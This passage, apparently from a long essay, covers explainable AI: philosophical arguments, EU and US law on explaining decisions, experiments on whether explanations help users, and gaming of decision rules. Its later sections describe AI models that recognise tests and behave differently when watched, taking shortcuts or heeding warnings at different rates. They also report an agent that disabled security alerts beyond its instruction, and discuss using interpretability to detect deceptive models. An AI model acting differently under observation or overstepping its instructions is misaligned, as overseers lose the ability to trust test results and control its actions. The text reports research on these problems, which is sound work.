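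Robbins's more ambitious argument is that explainable machine learning is pointless where reasons are needed. Someone has to check whether the model's reasons are acceptable, and can do so only by knowing which considerations should count. But he says anyone who knows that could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that judging reasons is easier than writing rules. People can tell whether someone is driving well, and for the right reasons, but can't write down complete instructions for driving. A loan officer may also know that debts and missed payments are relevant without knowing that one missed payment should count as much as an extra 15 percentage points of income spent on debt, as it does in the model above. A model can learn that number in training and still be readable,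 like the pneumonia model whose curves doctors could inspect and redraw. Robbins's choice between opaque learning and handwritten rules therefore leaves out a good option.

He also assumes the explanation is for the person using the model, who has to be able to overrule it. He mentions recourse only in a note, as a separate goal. An applicant aiming for the 30% target doesn't need a list of acceptable considerations, so the supposed catch doesn't affect her.

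A lender can accept much of Robbins's view and still use an opaque model. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that people need the final decision explained. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough and sends the others to an employee, who assesses them without AI assistance and can give reasons for any rejection. A lender could likewise approve clear cases automatically and send the rest to loan officers. It would have to pay for the extra reviews, and the loan officers might predict defaults less accurately than the model.

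Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. This is a serious objection if explanations are mainly for catching errors. It has less force if explanations are for recourse, because every refused applicant may want to know how to qualify, even when the refusal was correct.

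Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. An explanation must be true and independently checkable to help people advocate for themselves, and the two argue that meeting those requirements makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They accept that legality, fairness and trust can justify full explanations in particular cases. Their argument seems to fit choosing a company's next chief executive better than consumer lending, where a lender can settle on its criteria in advance.

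Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. On such a view, an opaque refusal could wrong the applicant even if she had no plans to contest it or apply again.

### Where the law draws the line

The main legal duties to explain a decision apply even when the decision was correct. Under European law, the duty depends on how seriously the decision affects someone, while US credit law requires reasons for refusing credit of any amount.

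| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
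| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action, whether a person or a model decided | The specific principal reasons |

Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

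The word "solely" left a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores, but a bank decides whether to lend. An applicant refused by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA withheld the weights of the factors as a trade secret. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation of its logic, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

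A second ruling, on 27 February 2025, dealt with what a company must disclose. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. She could tell from the score that something was odd, but not what it was. The small sum suggests that a "significant" effect need not involve much money.

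The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the third answer in the loan example. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret can't simply withhold it. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must inform an authority or court, which then balances the competing interests.

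These GDPR duties already apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. The article would still cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice using a system's output. Credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed high-risk duties set out in a different chapter to December 2027. Article 86 still depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so a refused borrower may have difficulty relying on it before then. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper on the AI Act and the GDPR, describes such rights as reassuring but ultimately misleading, because legal reasoning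 and machine reasoning are too different.

The American duty is older and more specific. A lender that refuses credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets lenders choose them by comparing her with the average applicant. It also says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so her notice could list "length of employment" without saying that two years was too short.

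Vredenburgh contrasts this with US employment law, which generally requires employers to justify a decision only after evidence of discrimination appears. She thinks the difference is defensible because one credit decision usually matters more to a person than one employer's rejection, and because she regards credit as an entitlement. Her defense is harder to accept when a person has several lenders to choose from, and Vredenburgh herself says that individual explanations are less necessary where lenders use varied scoring models.

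In the loan example, the American notice would give the applicant the list of factors, which would help her find errors but leave her to guess how much she has to change. The 2025 European ruling might entitle her to the 30% target if the decision was fully automated. Neither clearly requires the lender to justify penalizing people for a short time in a job when they have taken time off to care for a relative.

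## Whether explanations deliver what is asked of them

An explanation may not help the person who needs it. A lender's notice may list the true reasons for refusing a loan, but the applicant may misread them or find nothing she can act on. Doctors who can see why a model suspects pneumonia may diagnose no better than doctors who see only its answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help in such cases. Another question is whether something other than an explanation would help these people more.

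### Krishnan's argument that interpretability is only a means

In "Against Interpretability" (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is not worth requiring for its own sake, because people who ask for it want something else, such as a fair or safe model, and there may be other ways to get that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, quotes her complaint that the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space" by treating one possible solution as the problem itself. The review therefore recommends that researchers compare interpretability with other methods wherever safety is at stake.

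Krishnan also objects to the concept. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, people may want to understand a model's output, its inner workings or the justification for its output. In a neural network, it is possible to understand one of these without understanding another. Tracing an input through the network identifies a cause of the output, but that may not justify the output any more than a record of which neurons fired would justify a person's answer to a question.

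This comparison fits a large network better than the three-factor loan model described earlier, whose inputs are all things a loan officer might mention. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. A lender could therefore justify a refusal persuasively with reasons that played no part in its calculation. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which inputs the model used and whether they are good grounds for refusing her.

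Krishnan does not claim a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and her argument leaves room for it where the alternatives are worse. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draws a practical rule from her argument, which is that one should decide what needs explaining, to whom and for what purpose before choosing a method. The same explanation can suit one purpose and fail at another. Suppose a notice says that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £35,000. If she earns £53,000, she will see that someone has swapped two digits. If she does earn £35,000, the notice is less useful as advice on how to qualify, because it ignores how one change in her life affects another. She might have to change jobs to earn more, and the job change would count against her in the loan model.

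### What could take an explanation's place

| Purpose | Alternative to an explanation | What the alternative can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting discrimination | Comparing outcomes between groups | Groups that nobody thought to compare |
| Establishing safety | Trials, and tests designed to provoke failures | Very rare failures and later changes in conditions |
| Finding causes | Experiments | Causes that nobody thought to test, or could not test ethically |
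| Deciding how far to rely on a model | Practice with it and a record of its errors | Cases unlike any so far |
| Contesting a decision | Seeing one's own records, or having a person decide afresh | Whether a wrong entry affected the result |
| Learning how to qualify | None | |
| Judging whether a rule is acceptable | None | |

For the first three purposes, the alternative is often better than an explanation because it directly measures what people care about. The audits of job advertisements found skews that the delivery code would not have revealed. For the fourth, *Trust in AI* argues that interacting with a black box is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. This is plausible for a spam filter, whose user sees thousands of its decisions, but less so for a risk score, because the judge who consults it may never learn what the defendants went on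 to do.

The alternatives to explanation are weaker for decision subjects. Zerilli points out in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that a person may need to know how a model reached a decision about her in order to challenge it. With access to her file, she could find a wrong entry but not learn whether it affected the decision. The last two purposes have no alternative, since telling someone what would have got her the loan, or what the lender's rule is, already explains something. However, neither purpose requires an account of every step in the calculation.

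One other purpose has no complete substitute: finding an unsuspected fault before it harms anyone, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma.

### Experiments with flat prices and X-rays

Many people who ask for a readable model expect its users to notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same flats and nearly all the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates had to come from how the model was presented.

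In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On average, people's adjustments made the predictions worse, so following the model more closely would have improved their accuracy.

The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this flat $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the $350,000 weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, had the same result.

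The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's unusual combination of rooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but the difference was not significant among those who saw the message.

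The participants were members of the public working on one simple task, and the invented flat had no true price. Although the readable weights hindered participants, they helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues investigate the model. The researchers saw from the weights that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the misleading flats. They say that this would have been harder with a black box.

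Experts can miss a model's faults too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in the medical journal *JAMA*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Some of the models the clinicians consulted were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model. A biased model's heatmap could highlight areas with little bearing on the diagnosis, which should have been a warning. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

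| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the biased models, close to the share assumed for the loan in the cost test. But the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the true share could be zero or more than half.

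Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than a single randomised one, because experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks and participants, but it suggests that explanations do not have a large benefit in every setting.

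*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews research on why explanations might not deliver what is asked of them. Many participants hardly engage with explanations, and some feel they understand a system better even when the explanation contains no useful information. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong advice and sometimes made them more likely to accept it. Measures such as making people decide before seeing the advice slightly reduced their acceptance of wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked these measures least.

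### What differed when explanations helped

Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that explanations helped experts in two experiments. Factory workers inspected electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. All had a model's prediction, and some also had a heatmap explaining it. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and by 4.7 points among the radiologists.

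A heatmap in the factory shows the worker where on the product to look for the defect, so he can check the model's answer quickly without understanding the model. The heatmaps from the biased models in the *JAMA* study helped less in this way. A doctor who noticed that a heatmap highlighted the wrong area had reason to distrust the model but still had to find the right diagnosis.

Experiments with mazes support this account. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. When the maze was easy, people could check the answer just as well without an explanation.

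An explanation that is easier to check can make correct advice more convincing without making wrong advice easier to reject. Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The explanations either highlighted the relevant area or showed similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with similar images. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively.

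Results from 2025 are also mixed. Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with a system that gave explanations in their own terms than with one that gave only a diagnosis, though the study used just 16 images. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, studied 306 people who explored a model's reasons through either a dashboard or a conversation. The conversation group understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much, and a more fluent conversational version built on a large language model increased this overreliance.

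So an organisation that justifies explanations by saying they help staff catch errors should test whether they do so when the model is wrong. For important decisions that people have time to consider, Miller suggests that the system give evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. He argues for this design but does not test it in his paper.

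### Whether an approximate explanation can be trusted

The weights in the flat-price experiments described the model exactly, but a post-hoc explanation of a black box may not. This is Rudin's main objection to such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that if an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be the same as the model and nobody would need the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

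This argument is convincing for explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but it does not apply to more limited ones. For example, "You would have been approved if debts took 30% of your income" leaves out nearly everything about a black box model but can still be exactly true of it, and the lender can check it by running the model again with that figure.

Rudin then considers an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that because a tenth of its explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations, and so nobody can trust the black box either. The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a black box answers yes-or-no questions and tests have shown that it is right 95% of the time. An explanation model that agrees with it on 90% of cases must be right between 85% and 95% of the time, depending on where the two disagree. The black box's accuracy is still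 95%, because it was measured against known answers. If the explanation model also reaches 95%, that is a good reason to use it instead, and this is Rudin's stronger point.

If a lender explains its decisions with a stand-in model that agrees with them 90% of the time, it can run both models on every application and withhold the explanations where they disagree. But a stand-in with 90% agreement may still be unable to explain a single refusal. If the lender approves 90% of applicants, a stand-in that approves everyone reaches that rate. The lender should therefore report how often the two models agree on refusals.

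An explanation model can match every prediction of the original and still misdescribe how it works, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. It appears to depend on age in a nonlinear way, and race may have stood in for the part of that relationship that the linear model could not fit. An explanation that attributes a defendant's high score to his being Black could then predict the score well but be false about how COMPAS produced it.

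Heatmaps can fail in a similar way. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute". Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same heatmaps. Those heatmaps showed edges in the picture and very little about what the network had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of control for every explanation, comparing it with what the method would produce if there were nothing to explain.

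Looking inside a network does not always show which explanation of its behaviour is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible accounts of a network's calculation can fit its behaviour, even under strict tests that change its internal states and check the effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that an explanation still has practical value if it lets engineers reliably change a model's behaviour, even when nobody can prove that it describes the true calculation.

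How faithful an explanation must be depends on its use. Zech and colleagues (2018) discovered that a network trained to detect pneumonia was using the word "portable" printed on some X-rays, which reflected the equipment used, not the disease. Rudin says even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. An engineer can treat such an explanation as a clue and test it by covering the word. A borrower who is refused a loan can't test what the lender tells her, so the lender should tell her only what it has checked against the model.

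### What a readable model costs in accuracy

These difficulties would matter less if developers could use readable models without losing accuracy. Rudin says that they usually can when the data come as a table of meaningful features. Her best-known example replaces COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that an algorithm derived from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is

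- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else they predict no arrest. On the Florida data, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error.

The simpler rules also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of COMPAS's 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* describes the case of Mr Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

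The comparison shows that a secret model can be no better than a public one, but it doesn't test whether a more complex model would have done better. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. Her other evidence does compare simple models with complex ones. Studies of recidivism found that readable models and standard machine learning methods were about equally accurate. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it, yet readable models performed just as well. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on fixed data varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results let the team correct the data, which helped much more than changing the algorithm.

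Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how results can go either way. They treat interpretability as a restriction on the set of models that training may choose from, and split a model's error into two parts, much like the bias and variance described earlier:

error = lowest error possible within the set + extra error from choosing with limited data.

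Restricting the set of models can only raise the first part of the error or leave it unchanged, but it may reduce the second. In an invented example, the two parts are 8% and 5% for a flexible set of models and 10% and 1% for a readable set. The readable model has the lower total error, 11% against 13%. With far more data, the second parts might shrink to 1% and 0.2%, and the flexible model would have the lower total, 9% against 10.2%.

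*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) adds that a trade-off arises only if none of the most accurate models is interpretable. Rudin hypothesizes that this is rare, because many different models are about equally accurate (the Rashomon effect) and at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. This is much less plausible when individual features mean nothing alone, as with pixels or pieces of sound, and Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech.

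Two benchmarks show how much accuracy can be lost by using a simple model. LeCun and colleagues (1998) compared methods of reading handwritten digits. A linear model that gives each pixel a weight misread 12% of them, while a small neural network misread 0.95%. If errors are independent, the linear model would read only 53% of five-digit postcodes correctly, compared with 95% for the network. People would have to catch more than nine in ten of the linear model's mistakes to match the network's accuracy. For text, Socher and colleagues (2013) tested a simple model based on word counts, which correctly classified 81.8% of sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. BERT, the early language model mentioned above, later reached 94.9%, partly because it takes into account how the surrounding words affect the meaning of a word such as "good".

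| Data | Readable model | Less readable or secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | Three rules | COMPAS, with similar error rates |
| Credit records (FICO) | Additive model | Black boxes, with no difference in performance |
| Pneumonia records | Curves and pairs, AUC 0.857 | Random forest, AUC 0.846 |
| Handwritten digits | Weighted pixels, 12% error | Neural network, 0.95% error |
| Film reviews | Word counts, 81.8% correct | BERT, 94.9% correct |

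The first three rows support Rudin and the last two support her critics, so neither side's evidence settles the question for the kind of data the other side used. Rudin does offer a way to reduce the loss of accuracy on images. She and her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. In the published results, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. But a deep network still computes each similarity in a way that nobody can easily follow, so a user can see which heads the model rates as similar but not why.

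A less accurate model does not always lead to worse decisions, because people may use it better, as Fazelpour argues. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise judges medical models partly by how well doctors decide with them. The experiments above suggest that organisations should measure this benefit before relying on it. They could at least routinely measure the loss in accuracy. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate a readable model would be. For tabular data, that would usually be an easy way to settle the dispute case by case.

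### When people might game the rule

Some organisations withhold explanations because people could use them to cheat. In the credit-card example from *Importance of Interpretability*, a loan applicant gives up a card until the loan comes through. This works because the number of cards is a proxy, which correlates with the risk of default without causing it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 borrowers have at most two cards and 5% of them default, while 200 have more and 12% of them default. If people who are short of money tend to open more cards, the lender can use the number of cards to predict who will default. It then publishes its rule, which is to approve only people with at most two cards, and 100 people from the second group give up enough cards to qualify. They are still short of money, so 12 of them default. Now 900 people have at most two cards, 52 of them (5.8%) default,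 and the lender has approved 100 loans it would have refused before.

Suppose instead that extra cards cause defaults by tempting people to run up debts. Someone who gives up a card then becomes a safer borrower, so the lender benefits when borrowers know the rule. Rudin similarly argues that if people can game a system, it was probably designed badly, because improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy.

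People can game a system even when its inputs are causes, so Molnar's claim that they can do so only when the inputs are proxies is slightly too strong. Even if having more credit cards does cause defaults, an applicant can close one to get the loan and open another afterward. Income affects whether someone can repay, but an applicant can lie about it. Disclosing a causal rule is safe only if the lender can verify the facts and they stay true for the length of the loan.

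Sometimes no such inputs are available. In the two-word spam filter, the message with a spam probability of 0.88 would drop to 0.27 if "george" made up 1% of its words and the share of "free" stayed the same. A spammer who knew this could add the word to every message without making the messages any less unwelcome. The sender controls the whole text, so almost any clue in it can be manipulated the same way. Keeping the weights secret is reasonable here because spammers aren't entitled to an explanation, though they may still discover the rule by sending test messages.

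The argument for secrecy is much weaker for loans. American lenders have for decades had to disclose their main reasons for refusing applicants, and they still use credit scores. The argument fails altogether for proxies that nobody can change. Age and past offences may not cause future crimes, but a defendant who learns the three Florida rules can't change his age or record before the hearing.

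## General-purpose AI models, where tests cover little of the use

A lender uses a credit model only to turn a few facts about an applicant into a risk score. A large language model, which produces text in response to whatever a user types, may write a birthday message for one person and fix billing software for the next. Nobody can list its tasks beforehand, because its users invent them. Many companies also run language models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by issuing commands, editing files or sending messages.

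A task this open is hard to specify completely. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent also applied the instruction to notifications from a monitoring system and turned off security alerts. The user had presumably not thought about security alerts when writing the instruction.

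### Slogans and customer records

Suppose a shoe shop uses a language model to write ten advertising slogans. An employee reads them in a minute and throws out the bad ones, and a dull slogan that gets through loses the shop a few clicks. She doesn't need to know why the model produced a slogan, because she can judge it by reading it. If one calls the shoes waterproof, she has to ask the manufacturer, because an explanation from the model wouldn't establish whether they are. The shop can do without an explanation only if she reads the slogans. If it published thousands unread, it could mislead many customers before anyone noticed.

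If the shop lets the same model change its customer records, an error can do far more harm, and nobody has a good estimate of how often one will happen. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says one reason many financial and safety-critical businesses don't use such models is that developers can't fully set limits on the models' behaviour, and a small number of mistakes could be very harmful.

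Testing is a poor substitute for those limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents carry out ten million tasks a day and permanently destroy data in one task per million, or ten times a day. By the rule of three, ruling out this rate would take three million test tasks without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble ones that users have not yet thought of. Some tasks take an agent hours, and the developer may replace the model within months.

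Neither of the 2017 exemptions therefore covers a general-purpose model as a whole, though either may cover a particular use of it. For example, a shop that uses the model only to sort customer emails into five folders can test it on a few thousand past emails, much as a developer tests a spam filter.

### Models that recognise a test

Long testing can replace explanation only if a system behaves in tests as it does in use. The aircraft system TCAS runs the same calculation whether an encounter is real or simulated, but language models often respond to signs that a situation is artificial. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, without implying that the model is conscious. They apply the term when a model writes that its task looks like a test, or when they can detect that the model's internal numbers differ between tests and ordinary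 use.

Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents at work it scored 0.95, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. The models guessed "test" too often, and being asked sometimes made them suspect one. The scores therefore measure how well models can detect tests when asked, which may differ from how often they suspect a test unprompted.

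*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction inside six models, using linear probes like those that found Newton's forces in the orbit networks. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This is well short of perfect, and a probe may partly pick up differences in style. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better. According to Infobae, OpenAI also sees this ability growing with each generation, so a newer model may detect a test that an older one did not.

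A short calculation shows how this distorts a test result. Let a be the share of cases that a model treats as tests, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and m₂ its rate in all others. Its overall rate is

rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂.

Suppose that a, the share of cases the model treats as tests, is 0.7 during testing and 0.1 in real use, and that the model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and 5% of the others. The measured rate of misbehavior is then 2.2% in testing, but the rate in use is 4.6%. If the 1% and 5% are swapped, the rate is 3.8% in testing and 1.4% in use. Running more test cases would make the estimate of the testing rate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

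### Warnings in tests and in real work

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across something like a warning or a restriction. They compared how often the agents respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

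The models' success depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the right objective, which was respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. Some other difference between the cases could have explained both the guesses and the results, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

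A developer who relied on that test would have been too pessimistic about these models, but tests can also make a model look better than it is. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the line reduced the figure only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line also came close to naming the objective, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

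### Amodei and Nanda on finding deception

Amodei thinks a model's outward behaviour is especially poor evidence of whether it is deceitful. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He expects very powerful systems soon, is "very concerned" about deploying them without better interpretability, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wants researchers to develop a kind of brain scan that would check a model for many faults at once. He would require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but he doesn't call for a ban on unscanned models or a law requiring scans, because it isn't yet clear what such a law should make companies do.

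Amodei's own account shows how far off the scan was in 2025. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features (internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million is 3% of a billion. In an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately put a fault into a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result was encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find.

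Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that looking inside models was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that interpretability, like behavioural testing, falls short of that standard. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the best tools for separating them introduce errors. A search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Without major breakthroughs, he expects neither approach to be highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people, though he admits that forecasting research is "highly questionable". He would use interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

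The value of a second layer of checking depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose that tests miss 20% of dangerous faults and an examination of the model's internals misses 50%. Together they miss only 10% if their misses are independent, but 20% if the examination finds only faults that the tests also find. Evaluation awareness is a reason to hope for some independence, because a fault that a model doesn't display in a test may still leave traces inside it.

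Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Nanda added a note to his post conceding that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path, and Amodei wants his scan used alongside other methods. They differ mainly over how good the scan can get. Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable one within five to ten years. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 his team had given up the goal of understanding models completely and was working on narrower problems where it could measure success.

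### Interpretations that could turn out wrong

Anyone who relies on an interpretation of a model's internals needs to know whether it is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretations should meet three standards. A test must be able to prove the interpretation wrong, other runs and other data must give the same interpretation, and the interpretation must predict failures that nobody has yet seen.

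Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would make the translation biased, or to men, in which case the model is following ordinary grammar. Researchers can't tell which from the training data, but they can test the model on sentences about female doctors, where the neuron would be active only if it responds to doctors.

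An interpretation can also fail when the data change, just as a test score can. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature didn't carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Their own assessment of four common families of methods is sobering:

| Method | Can a test prove it wrong? | Reproducible? | Predicts new failures? |
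|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which separate internal numbers into candidate concepts | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base predictions on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights each part of its input | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

### What Anthropic found inside Claude

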